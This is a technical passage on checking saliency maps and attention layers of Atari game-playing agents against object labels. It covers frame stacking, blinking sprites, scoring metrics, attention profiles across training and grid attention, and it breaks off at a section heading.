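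The agent has to learn in the rewritten game, because Delfosse and colleagues found that small differences between simulators prevent trained policies from transferring directly. They also warn that collisions may not work exactly as in the original, which matters more for studying overlaps than for most other purposes. Their trained agents often did worse after the game was changed, even when the change made it easier. If saliency shifts when a ghost moves onto a fruit, the cause may be the overlap, or it may be that the agent has never seen a ghost there. Moving the ghost to an equally unusual place where it overlaps nothing would help to distinguish these causes.

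## Objects that move or blink

A single mask can't cover a moving ball, because the agent's observation shows the ball four times, once in each stacked frame. In the custom Pong of Beylier and colleagues, the balls move four pixels across and two up or down per frame on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels. Suppose a ball two pixels wide and four tall is moving right and down. The table gives its top left corner (column, row) in each frame of the stack, first for an agent that sees every frame and then for one with a frame skip of four:

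| Frame in the stack | Every frame seen | Frame skip of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest | (60, 40) | (60, 40) |
| One earlier | (56, 38) | (44, 32) |
| Two earlier | (52, 36) | (28, 24) |
| Three earlier | (48, 34) | (12, 16) |

Even without a frame skip, the ball moves twice its own width from one frame to the next, so the newest frame's mask covers no part of the ball in the three older frames. With a frame skip of four, the ball crosses more than half the screen within one observation. Beylier and colleagues describe stacking four consecutive frames, but they also used a standard wrapper that skips frames by default, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, so either column could describe what their agents saw.

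Using the newest mask for all four frames undercounts the saliency on objects that move. Suppose a map puts 10 units of saliency on the ball and 10 on the displayed score in every frame. The score never moves, so its mask covers all 40 of its units, while the ball's mask covers only the 10 in the newest frame. The score then appears to have 80% of the 50 units covered, although each object should get half of the total.

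The paddles in custom Pong move two pixels per frame. If a paddle eight pixels tall keeps moving in one direction, the newest mask covers 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of it in the four frames, or 62.5% on average. If the paddle stands still, the mask covers all of it in every frame. An agent that waits for the ball would therefore seem to attend to its paddle more than one that keeps moving, even if the paddle had the same saliency in both agents' maps.

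Some observations include much older frames. For one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a fifth frame, the screen from when the agent last received a reward. That frame could be hundreds of steps old, and its mask has to come from the same step.

OCAtari can supply a label for each frame on request. One setting returns the last four lists of boxes instead of pictures. Someone who needs both can save the list after every step, but should copy the numbers rather than save references to the objects. OCAtari passes the same list of objects to its memory reader each time, so four saved references could all show the newest position. Another function overlays the last four frames, with older ones fainter, and draws boxes around the current objects. In Pong, the picture would show up to four balls, with a box around only the newest.

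### Choosing masks that fit the map

An evaluator can ignore the older frames, give each frame its own mask, or merge the four masks into one and apply this union to every frame. To compare these choices, take the ball without a frame skip and two maps of 100 units each. Both maps put 10 units per frame on the ball's path and 15 per frame on background far away from it. The first map marks the ball only where it is in each frame. The second marks all four positions in every frame, with 2.5 units on each. The ball's measured share is then:

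| Labels | Ball marked where it is | Whole path marked in every frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest frame only, older frames ignored | 40% | 10% |
| Newest mask on all four frames | 10% | 10% |
| One mask per frame | 40% | 10% |
| Union of masks on all four frames | 40% | 40% |

Applying the newest mask or the union of the masks to all four frames doesn't distinguish the two maps, but using a separate mask for each frame does. Ignoring the older frames gives the same results here, but only because the saliency is the same in every frame. That method would miss an agent's reliance on where the ball was earlier.

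A map that marks the whole path may still be correct. If the ball's previous position lit up in the newest frame, the ball would seem to have stopped, and the network might respond strongly. The gradient could therefore be large at a pixel that shows only background. It seems best to report the ball and the rest of its path separately, which gives 10% and 30% for the second map.

Relevance propagation, as Beylier and colleagues use it, can also mark the ball's path because of its rule for the first layer. A neuron in that layer receives input from the same small window in all four frames, and the rule divides the neuron's relevance among those inputs in proportion to their squared weights alone. If the weights are equally large for each frame, each frame gets a quarter of the relevance, even if the ball was in the window in only one of them.

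Gradients and relevance propagation give a value for every pixel in all four frames, but the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues changes only the newest frame. Beylier and colleagues did the same when they applied the method to stacked frames. A blur map therefore needs only the newest mask, and a fair comparison with a gradient map should use only the gradient map's newest frame.

Blurring one frame can also make the ball seem less important than it is. A network could still estimate the blurred ball's position from its earlier positions, which remain in the older frames or in the agent's memory of them. This may be why the Pong maps of Greydanus and colleagues showed so little saliency on the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. It doesn't explain why the saliency centred on the ball once the agent had hit a shot that the opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues gave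 a similar explanation for the low saliency, that the ball moves predictably. Neither explanation implies that the agent could play without seeing the ball.

Huber and colleagues seem to alter all four frames at once, since they count 84 pixels as about 1.2% of the state, which is right for 84 × 84 positions but not for 28,224 separate values. A small black patch covering the same place in every frame erases the newest ball when placed at one position and an older ball when placed at another. The resulting map can show the ball's path as a row of four spots, and the union is the right label for such a map.

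### Sprites that blink

The Atari 2600 can display only a limited number of sprites at once, so some games draw a sprite in one frame and leave it out of the next. *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution on Distributed FPGAs for Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2020) describes sprites that appear in half of the frames for this reason. These sprites flicker to a human viewer, and an agent that skips frames may never see them.

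Mnih and colleagues found that a frame skip of four made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so they used a frame skip of three for that game. For example, if a game draws a laser only in odd-numbered frames, an agent that sees frames 4, 8 and 12 never sees the laser, while one that sees frames 3, 6, 9 and 12 sees it half the time.

The usual solution now is the merging step in Stable-Baselines3, which keeps the higher value at each pixel of the last two frames. Gymnasium, a library of environments for training agents, does the same by default. Any two successive frames include an odd-numbered one, so the laser is in every merged picture. A sprite that the game draws in only one frame out of four could still be missing from every merged picture.

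The merged picture combines the last two frames, but OCAtari reads the memory only once, after the last frame. If the game drew a blinking laser only in the earlier frame, the picture shows the laser's earlier position, while the label gives its current one. A colour filter run on the last frame wouldn't find the laser.

An object that doesn't blink appears twice in one picture if it moves fast enough. With a frame skip of four, the newest picture in custom Pong combines a frame with the ball at column 56 and one with the ball at column 60. The ball is two pixels wide, so there is a gap between the two copies. The whole stack contains eight copies of the ball, and the newest mask covers one of them.

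The simplest fix is to make a mask for each of the two frames and merge the masks as well. This works for a bright ball on a dark background. For a dark object on a bright background, the merged picture keeps the bright background wherever either frame shows it, so the object remains only where its two positions overlap, and the correct mask is that overlap. A dark ball with the size and speed of the one in custom Pong would disappear.

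Colour filters also have to run before the frames are merged. A pixel that is red (200, 0, 0) in one frame and blue (0, 0, 200) in the next becomes purple (200, 0, 200), so a filter for either colour would miss it.

OCAtari can produce its own 84 by 84 pixel grey frames from the current screen, without merging. The picture and the label then refer to the same moment, but a blinking object can be missing from the picture. These frames also differ from those most agents were trained on. For an agent trained on merged frames, it is safer to keep the merged frames and correct the masks.

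Blinking can make memory labels look less accurate than they are. Delfosse and colleagues found slightly lower precision in Ms. Pac-Man because ghosts blink and objects overlap, but they kept tracking the invisible ghosts because this is useful for training programs that follow objects. If the game draws a ghost in half of the frames and the memory mode lists it in all of them, the labels for that ghost have a precision of 50% when tested against single frames. But an agent that receives merged frames may see the ghost in every one, so labeling it every time would be correct for that agent.

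### Screens that freeze

The picture and the memory can also differ for more than one frame. Delfosse and colleagues write that in many games the picture freezes after certain events, such as the player's death, while the memory doesn't change. The game doesn't draw some objects for a few frames, but the memory mode can keep them on its list, and a mask made from that list then marks empty background.

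Delfosse and colleagues consider this harmless for playing because the agent can't influence the game during these frames. That is also a good reason to leave them out of an attention profile. With four stacked frames, the last frozen frame remains in the next three observations, so those observations should be left out too.

The wrapper affects where frozen frames appear in an episode. By default, Stable-Baselines3 ends the episode when the agent loses a life, then starts the next one with a single idle step instead of restarting the game. A program that samples the beginning of each episode could therefore collect many frozen frames. Gymnasium doesn't end the episode at a lost life by default, so frozen frames can appear in the middle. With either wrapper, a drop in the number of lives is a useful sign that frozen frames may follow.

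Explosions cause the opposite disagreement. In Space Invaders, the memory mode drops an alien once it has exploded, while a colour filter may still find its remains on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues saw their critic's saliency map highlight an alien that the agent had just shot. That saliency could count as "alien" with a colour filter but as background with memory labels. A separate label for explosions would avoid having to choose between the two.

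### Can speed be labelled?

OCAtari can store an object's change in position since the previous step as a number, which gives its speed, something a mask can't show. The memory mode can do this because it follows each object through time. The vision mode makes a new list of objects at every step, so two aliens could swap places on the list. If they were standing still at columns 50 and 60, subtracting the old positions from the new ones in list order would give speeds of +10 and −10 instead of 0.

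The stored speed is a displacement per step, so it depends on the frame skip. It can also be misleading when an object changes direction within a step. If the custom Pong ball moves four pixels right twice, bounces off the paddle and moves four pixels left twice, its horizontal displacement is zero although it never stopped. An object with no stored previous position also gets a speed of zero, however fast it is moving.

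Even a perfect speed label doesn't say how much saliency belongs to speed. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the positions of moving objects in the last two frames, which is enough to work out speed by subtraction. Suppose such an agent's output depends on the ball's current row $y_t$ and on how far it has moved since the previous row $y_{t-1}$:

$$f = y_t + 2(y_t - y_{t-1}) = 3y_t - 2y_{t-1}$$

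If the inputs are the current and previous rows, the gradients are 3 and −2, so the current row gets 60% of the absolute saliency and the previous row gets 40%. If the inputs are the current row and the displacement, the gradients are 1 and 2, so the displacement gets 67%. Both versions compute the same function, but only the second has an input that could be labeled "speed".

Taking absolute values of the gradients also discards their signs, which distinguish an agent that responds only to the difference between the two rows from one that responds to their average. The two rows' gradients are equal in size for both agents, but they have opposite signs for the first agent and the same sign for the second.

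With pictures, a researcher can use one mask per frame to change the ball's movement without changing its current position. In the example at the start of this section, the researcher would leave the newest ball at column 60 and move the older ones from columns 56, 52 and 48 to 64, 68 and 72, so that the ball appears to move left instead of right. The ball's speed in custom Pong is always the same, so reversing its direction gives a more familiar scene than making it faster. If the agent then chooses a different action, its decision depends on the older frames, most likely because they show where the ball is heading. That result could serve as a relevance label for the ball's direction, which the masks alone can't provide.

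## Scoring a saliency map against object labels

Once every object in a frame has a mask, a program can use a saliency map to compute a score for each object. Researchers borrowed most of these scoring methods from work on photographs, where the objects are larger and the network's output is usually a label for one of them.

### The brightest pixel

The pointing game considers only the brightest pixel of a map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it for image classifiers, networks that name what a photograph shows. If the map explains the output "zebra", it scores a hit when its brightest pixel lies on a labelled zebra and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each category is

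$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the average across categories. This rewards a map for having its peak in the right place, whatever the other pixels look like.

The researchers allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each label because some of their maps were only seven pixels across before enlargement. *There and Back Again* (2020) kept the same margin. This margin is reasonable for a photograph at least 224 pixels wide and tall, but on a game frame of 84 by 84 pixels, it would turn a ball of 2 by 4 pixels into a target of 32 by 34, which covers 15% of the frame.

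Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 69.5% on one of the two photo collections, slightly higher than relevance propagation scored with one of the networks (68.1%). Atari games need a similar baseline. In Breakout, always pointing at the middle of the wall would score 100% for the bricks while the wall is intact.

Games pose a bigger difficulty because the output "up" doesn't name an object. To count a saliency peak on the ball as a hit, someone has to decide that the agent should be responding to the ball, which requires a relevance label as well as a location label. Without relevance labels, a researcher can still count how often the peak lands on each object, but can't use those counts to grade the map.

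### The share of saliency inside the label

*Score-CAM* (2019) extended the pointing game to the whole map. Its energy-based version divides the saliency inside the label by the total:

$$E(o) = \frac{\sum_{p \in P_o} S_p}{\sum_{p} S_p}$$

Here $S_p$ is the saliency of pixel $p$ and $P_o$ is the set of pixels in the object's label. The formula printed in the paper has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it would always give 1. The paper's description in words matches the version above, as does the formula in *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021). The score is high when little of the saliency falls outside the object, whether the saliency inside covers the whole object or a single pixel.

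An object's share of the total saliency depends heavily on how the method scales its values. Suppose each of the ball's 8 pixels has a saliency of 10 and each of the other 7,048 pixels has 0.1. The ball's share is 80 out of 784.8, or 10%. If we square every value first, the share is 92%, although the pixels' ranking by saliency hasn't changed. This matters for Atari because the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues squares the change in the output, while gradient maps usually show absolute values.

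*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests maps on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. It uses the same share, which it calls "relevance mass accuracy", and adds "relevance rank accuracy", which doesn't change when the map is squared. If the mask has $K$ pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's $K$ brightest pixels that lie inside the mask. For a ball of 8 pixels, this score can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

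### Overlap after thresholding

The third approach turns the map into a shape and compares it with the label. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version, which keeps the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, draws a box around the largest connected patch, and computes its IoU with the labelled box. Some researchers also measure overlap with hand-drawn masks.

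A saliency map gets the highest overlap score when it covers the whole object and nothing else. This is an odd criterion for an explanation, because an agent may need only part of an object. A Pong agent could locate its paddle from the top edge alone, and a saliency map that faithfully showed this would score badly.

The table compares the three scores for a 2-by-4-pixel ball on an 84-by-84 frame. The pointing game uses no margin, and overlap compares the bright pixels directly with the mask to keep the arithmetic simple. The last map is a bell-shaped patch like the one the blur method would produce for an agent that uses only the ball, if the network's response is proportional to the blur's strength.

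| Map | Pointing game | Share inside label | Overlap at 20% of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ball pixel has 10% of the saliency, the rest is faint haze | hit | 10% | 0.13 |
| All ball pixels have a value of 9, one pixel beside the ball has 10 | miss | 88% | 0.89 |
| Blurred patch centred on the ball | hit | 10% | 0.06 |

The blurred patch would reach an IoU of 0.5 only with a threshold of about 82% of the map's maximum. A fixed threshold therefore disadvantages blurry maps. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* describes a fairer test, in which each method's threshold was chosen on separate images. The best threshold was 5 times the map's average value for gradient maps and equal to the average for relevance propagation.

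Which method was best depended on the score. The paper's own method, excitation backpropagation, passes the output back through positive connections only. A variant that subtracts the evidence shared with other categories won the pointing game on all three networks, but it put the box in the wrong place in 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for the plain version.

### The attention profile

The attention profile of Beylier and colleagues needs no target object, and no particular value counts as correct.

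For relevance propagation, the calculation makes two passes through the network. The first pass goes from the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, and gives each neuron $k$ a relevance $R_k$. The program keeps the smallest set of neurons $S$ that accounts for at least 90% of the total, which saves time and removes some noise. The second pass starts from each of these neurons separately, with a relevance of 1, and continues down to the pixels. This gives a map $R^{(k)}$ of what that neuron responds to. The profile combines the maps:

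$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, usually 50. Suppose three neurons have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The first two make up 90% of the total, so the program drops the third. If the first neuron's map has 0.5 on the ball and 0.2 on the paddle, and the second neuron's map has 0.1 and 0.6, then the ball gets 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3 and the paddle gets 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0. The remaining 2.7 is on other objects or the background. If the ball and the paddle are the only objects on the list, their shares are 52% and 48%.

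The formula averages amounts of relevance, so inputs that produce larger outputs get more weight. Suppose one input has a total relevance of 10 with 80% on the ball, and another has a total of 2 with 20% on the ball. Averaging the amounts first gives the ball 8.4 out of 12, or 70%, while averaging the two percentages gives 50%. A DQN's outputs estimate future reward, so its profile gives more weight to situations where that estimate is high.

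For other saliency maps, Beylier and colleagues use a simpler form:

$$\tilde{h}(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{p \in P_o} S_p(x)$$

The method takes the absolute value of each map and normalises it before adding up the pixels. If the normalised map sums to 1, the result is the energy share averaged over the inputs.

The two forms also explain slightly different things. Beylier and colleagues compute the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps for the last hidden layer, not for the action outputs. The blur map, for example, measures how much all 512 activations shift when a patch of the picture changes. A neuron that responds to the displayed score adds to this map even if it has no effect on the action outputs. In the relevance form, that neuron would have near-zero relevance and would probably be excluded.

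### Large objects collect more saliency

In Breakout, a full wall of bricks covers 5,184 pixels (144 by 36) and the ball covers 8 (2 by 4). A saliency map with the same value at every pixel contains no information about the agent, yet its total saliency over the bricks is 648 times its total over the ball.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* corrects for size by comparing averages per pixel:

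$$r(o) = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_o|}\sum_{p \in P_o} R_p}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, $|P_o|$ is the number of pixels in the object's label, and $N$ is the number in the whole frame. A uniform map gives every object a value of 1. The table shows both kinds of score for the earlier example map of Breakout, which has 15 of its 100 units on the ball, 10 on the paddle and 27 on the bricks. The calculations assume a paddle of 16 by 4 pixels and a frame of 160 by 210.

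| Object | Pixels | Share of a uniform map | Share of the example map | Relative relevance $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 8 | 0.02% | 15% | 630 |
| Paddle | 64 | 0.19% | 10% | 52.5 |
| Bricks | 5,184 | 15.4% | 27% | 1.75 |

The bricks have the highest total but the lowest average. The average seems the better guide to whether a map singles out an object, because a value as high as 630 would be hard to get by accident. But it can hide the important part of a large object. If 20 units fell on two bricks next to a hole, $r$ would be 70 for those two bricks and 1.3 for the whole wall. The average also depends on how tightly the label fits the object. The Breakout experiment in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* used a rectangle with two extra pixels on every side of the ball, which turns 8 pixels into 48. For a perfectly sharp map, this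 would cut the ball's $r$ to a sixth of its value. Reporting both the total and the average, along with each object's area, is safest.

Comparing agents on the same 50 inputs removes part of the problem. The wall is then equally large for every agent, so its size can't by itself explain why one agent has 60% on the bricks and another has 20%. Size can still matter if one agent's maps are noisier, because noise spread evenly over the frame adds 15.4% of its total to the bricks and almost nothing to the small objects. Two agents that don't respond to the bricks at all could get these same scores if their maps consist of such noise plus some saliency on the ball, paddle and score. The bricks would get 20% of the saliency on listed objects if noise made up 62% of the map, and 60% if it made up 91%.

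Beylier and colleagues tested the effect of size in custom Pong. When they doubled the size of the ball but not the paddles, agents had much more saliency on the ball before any training. An untrained agent has no strategy, so this increase must come from the picture and the saliency method. During training, saliency on the paddles fell, whereas it rose slightly in the standard game. The agents also learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. These changes during training look like a real change in strategy, although each condition had only three agents. The untrained network's saliency profile is a useful baseline because it shows how saliency is distributed before the agent has learned anything.

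### Breakout over 200 stages of training

In the Breakout experiment in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, the researchers trained DQN agents for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved the network after every epoch. They repeated the training six times. They recorded 2,000 frames of play by a fully trained agent, selected 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it, and gave these frames to every saved network. An early network would never have dug a tunnel itself, so the researchers needed these frames to test how it responded to one.

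Relevance on the ball was measured only while the ball was below the bricks, and relevance on the paddle only while its rectangle didn't overlap the ball's. The tunnel consisted of the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. Relative relevance rose first for the ball and a few epochs later for the paddle. The agents began trying to dig tunnels after roughly 40 epochs, and relevance on the tunnel grew until about the 80th epoch, then levelled off.

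Changing the network changed this sequence:

| Network | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three convolutional layers, two fully connected | early | rises until about epoch 80 |
| Two convolutional layers, two fully connected | about 5 epochs later | rises in two stages, to a higher level |
| Three convolutional layers, one fully connected | very early | never becomes important |

Convolutional layers detect local patterns, and fully connected layers combine information from the whole screen. The agent with one fully connected layer returned only about three out of four balls. The researchers concluded that the convolutional layers help the network recognise objects quickly, while longer-term strategy needs the layers above them. This fits the curves, but the evidence is only suggestive because the three designs also differ in their number of weights.

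They also varied the size of the replay memory, where a DQN stores past steps of play to learn from repeatedly. With a memory of 50,000 steps, relevance shifted to the tunnel earlier and more gradually, but reached a lower level. With 5 million, it shifted later and more abruptly, and ended up more concentrated on the tunnel. Their explanation is that a large memory stays full of unskilled early games for a long time, while a small one can't hold enough examples of skilled play.

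### Four algorithms in four games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. All used the same network design up to the last hidden layer. In Breakout, saliency at first changed in similar ways for all four algorithms. It fell on the bricks and the score display and rose on the ball and the paddle before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, saliency on the bricks rose back to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO.

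DQN also played worse, with a final score of about 200 compared with 400 for the others, so its high share could just reflect poor play. QR-DQN is more informative because it scored about as well as A2C and PPO and still had 60% of its saliency on the bricks.

To test whether agents trained with the same algorithm had similar profiles, Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). This computes the distance between every pair of profiles and ranks the distances from smallest to largest. With $M$ pairs, the statistic is

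$$R = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{between}} - \bar{r}_{\text{within}}}{M/2}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{between}}$ is the average rank of pairs from different algorithms and $\bar{r}_{\text{within}}$ is that of pairs from the same one. Forty agents form 780 pairs, 180 of them within an algorithm. If those 180 were the closest pairs of all, the average ranks would be 90.5 and 480.5, and $R$ would be exactly 1. If the algorithm made no difference, $R$ would be around 0.

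| Game | $R$ |
| --- | --- |
| Pong | 0.80 |
| Breakout | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 |

The $p$-value was 0.01 in every game. Beylier and colleagues compared each $R$ with 99 random reshufflings of the agents, so 0.01 is the lowest value the test could give, and no reshuffling gave an $R$ as high. The algorithms clearly have recognisable profiles. But $R$ uses only ranks, so it doesn't show how large the differences between algorithms are. If one algorithm always gave the ball 30% and another always gave it 31%, $R$ would also be close to 1.

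Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay memory caused the high share for bricks, since DQN and QR-DQN have one and A2C and PPO don't. They trained three agents per setting, with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps. With the larger memories, DQN's share for bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there. Recolouring the bricks also did less harm to DQN agents with small memories, so noisy maps alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

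If the label for the wall is a fixed rectangle, the "bricks" in this result also include the holes left by cleared bricks. The earlier experiment found that DQN agents had growing relevance on the tunnel, and that a larger replay memory concentrated it there. Some of the 60% could therefore be saliency on missing bricks. Scoring the cleared and surviving bricks separately would show whether it is.

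### Three sets of rewards in custom Pong

Custom Pong allows a comparison that object size can't distort, provided its two balls are the same size. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 A2C agents on each of three versions:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single ball | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | absent |
| Distractor | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | no reward |
| Dual | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | +1 for each hit, −1 for missing |

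Agents in the distractor version ended up with more saliency on the first ball, and agents in the dual version with more on the second. ANOSIM gave an $R$ of 0.97 for these two groups. The preference for the second ball makes sense because the opponent's paddle always follows the first, making it hard to score with, while every hit of the second earns a reward. The pattern stayed the same when Beylier and colleagues swapped the balls' colours and trained 20 new agents per version.

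Distractor agents still had some saliency on the second ball, although that ball never earned them any reward. In a separate test of which ball the agents went for, their choices matched the profiles, and the distractor agents still sometimes went for the second ball.

The versions also differ in how the second ball moves. It bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version and passes through the paddle in the dual version. The change in reward is the more obvious explanation for such a large effect, but keeping the dual version's movement and removing the reward for the second ball would have isolated the effect of the reward.

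### Does more saliency on objects mean a better map?

Beylier and colleagues preferred relevance propagation partly because the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps each put more than 60% of their saliency on the background in custom Pong.

The blur method produces a high background share by design. In the earlier example, the blur was much wider than the ball, so only about 10% of the saliency fell on the ball and the other 90% fell on the background, even though the agent used only the ball. The score measures how sharp the map is, and a blurry map can still correctly show which object matters.

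Gradient maps miss the ball for a different reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* repeated its Breakout measurements with gradients and found more saliency around the ball than on it, and none on the tunnel. Brightening a pixel next to the ball is a little like moving the ball there, so the saliency beside the ball shows where a change in its position would affect the output most. That is reasonable for a measure of sensitivity, but scoring against object labels counts this saliency as background. The lack of saliency on the tunnel is a more serious failing if the goal is to detect strategies.

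Beylier and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.1, which may have lowered its scores. In the CLEVR-XAI tests, SmoothGrad did best with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, its relevance mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower.

Relevance propagation can also get a high share for reasons unrelated to the agent. If it counts only positive contributions all the way down to the pixels, a black pixel gets no relevance because its value is zero. On a black background, nearly all the relevance would then land on the objects automatically. Both Atari studies avoid this by using squared weights in the first layer.

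A harder problem is that a saliency map may not reflect the network's later layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined relevance propagation and seven related methods, and found that only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the weights of later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) likewise describes the positive-contributions rule, which Beylier and colleagues use in the upper layers, as producing clear pictures that are insensitive to randomised weights. In a game-playing network, the early layers detect the ball and the later ones turn its position into a choice of action. A map that doesn't depend on the later layers could highlight the ball accurately whether the agent moves towards it or away from it.

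This probably doesn't make the profiles of Beylier and colleagues meaningless. Atari networks have few layers, and the profiles changed with training, algorithm and reward. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps also reproduced the main findings, including the high share for bricks and the preference for one ball over the other. But that agreement also weakens the original argument for relevance propagation, since three methods that put most of their saliency on the background led to the same conclusions. A useful check would be to randomise the weights of the last layers and recompute the share of saliency on objects. If the share stayed the same, it would be weak evidence of how the agent chooses its actions.

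The test is fairest when the background is irrelevant to the task. The CLEVR-XAI scenes show shapes on a uniform grey surface, and each simple question, such as what a certain sphere is made of, is about a single shape. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, so it must have been using that shape, and a map that highlights the background is very likely wrong. Relevance propagation did well here, which is better evidence for it than the Pong comparison, because Pong's background includes the walls, and an empty pixel can indicate that the ball isn't there.

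Without such a guarantee, the same score could reflect a flaw in the map or a property of the network. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) divides the relevance outside an object's box by the relevance inside it, and uses the ratio to measure how much an image classifier relies on context. The ratio was low for aeroplanes and sheep. Under this approach, a high ratio is a finding about the classifier, whereas Beylier and colleagues treat saliency on the background as a weakness of the saliency method. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a high share of saliency on the object would be misleading. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it, a map that merely redraws the dog passes the localisation test but doesn't show that the snow caused the error.

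In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) call overlap with bounding boxes a proxy that researchers fall back on because nobody knows a deep network's true reasons. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games. A researcher could use a saliency method to identify which memory byte controls a certain pixel, then check the result against the console's known workings. This would test the method against a mechanism instead of a location, but only the console's mechanism, so the network that plays the game would be as hard to check as before.

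## Testing attention layers and internal representations

Researchers compute the saliency maps discussed so far after an agent has finished training. Some agents instead contain an attention layer, a part of the network that gives each region of the screen a weight and passes on more information from regions with high weights. These weights form a coarse map, which researchers have to project onto the screen's pixels before they can compare it with object labels.

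### Attention over a grid

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent with such a layer. Convolutional layers turn each frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns. Every cell $(i,j)$ holds two lists of numbers: a key $K_{ij}$, used for matching, and a value $V_{ij}$, the content to pass on. The agent's memory supplies a third list, the query $q$. The attention layer then computes

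$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})} \qquad a = \sum_{ij} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ of the 540 cells add up to 1. If there were only three cells and their keys matched the query with strengths of 4, 1 and 1, the weights would be 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The agent uses the weighted sum $a$ and its memory to choose an action. It uses four queries at a time, so there are four maps for each frame.

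A cell with a high weight may still contribute little, because the layer multiplies the weight by the cell's value. A cell with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest, and found that scores in four games didn't get worse. This shows that the agent didn't need the cells with low weights, but not that it depended on every cell with a high one.

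The agent that Mott and colleagues studied sometimes attended to empty space. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it attended to points that a ball or bullet was about to cross, which they call "trip-wires". In Ms. Pac-Man, it attended to the paths ahead of the player. Much of this space would be background under object labels.

### A ball smaller than a cell

Each cell in this grid stands for about 8 by 8 pixels. Suppose the 2-by-4-pixel Pong ball has its top left corner at column 80, row 100, and one query gives these weights:

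| | Columns 72–79 | Columns 80–87 | Columns 88–95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rows 88–95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rows 96–103 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Rows 104–111 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The simplest way to map the attention weights back to pixels is to spread each weight evenly over its cell. The ball covers 8 of the 64 pixels in the middle cell, so it gets an eighth of 0.80, or 10%. The ball could occupy 35 positions within that cell, and the grid has only one weight for all of them. When the ball is at column 87, row 102, it touches four cells. If those cells share the 0.80 equally, the ball's share drops to 2.5%, although the agent attends to it as much as before.

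Adding the weights of all the cells the ball touches gives 80% in both positions. But a paddle in the same cell would also get 80%, so the method works only when the objects are well apart.

Enlarging the grid can also put the weights in the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, derive a formula for this shift. Take a picture $W$ pixels wide and a network that examines it through $N$ windows, each $L$ pixels wide and $S$ pixels further along than the last. For the centre of window $m$, counting from zero, the formula reduces to

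$$D = \left(mS + \frac{L}{2}\right) - \left(m + \frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{W}{N}$$

The first term is the window's actual position, and the second is where the enlarged map draws it. The three convolutional layers of a standard DQN act like seven windows across an 84-pixel frame, each 36 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels after the previous one. The first window is centred at pixel 18, but the enlarged map draws it at pixel 6. This 12-pixel shift shrinks to zero in the middle of the frame and grows to 12 pixels in the other direction at the right edge. An accurate label for a ball near either edge would not overlap the attention drawn on the map at all.

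### Where a cell's content comes from

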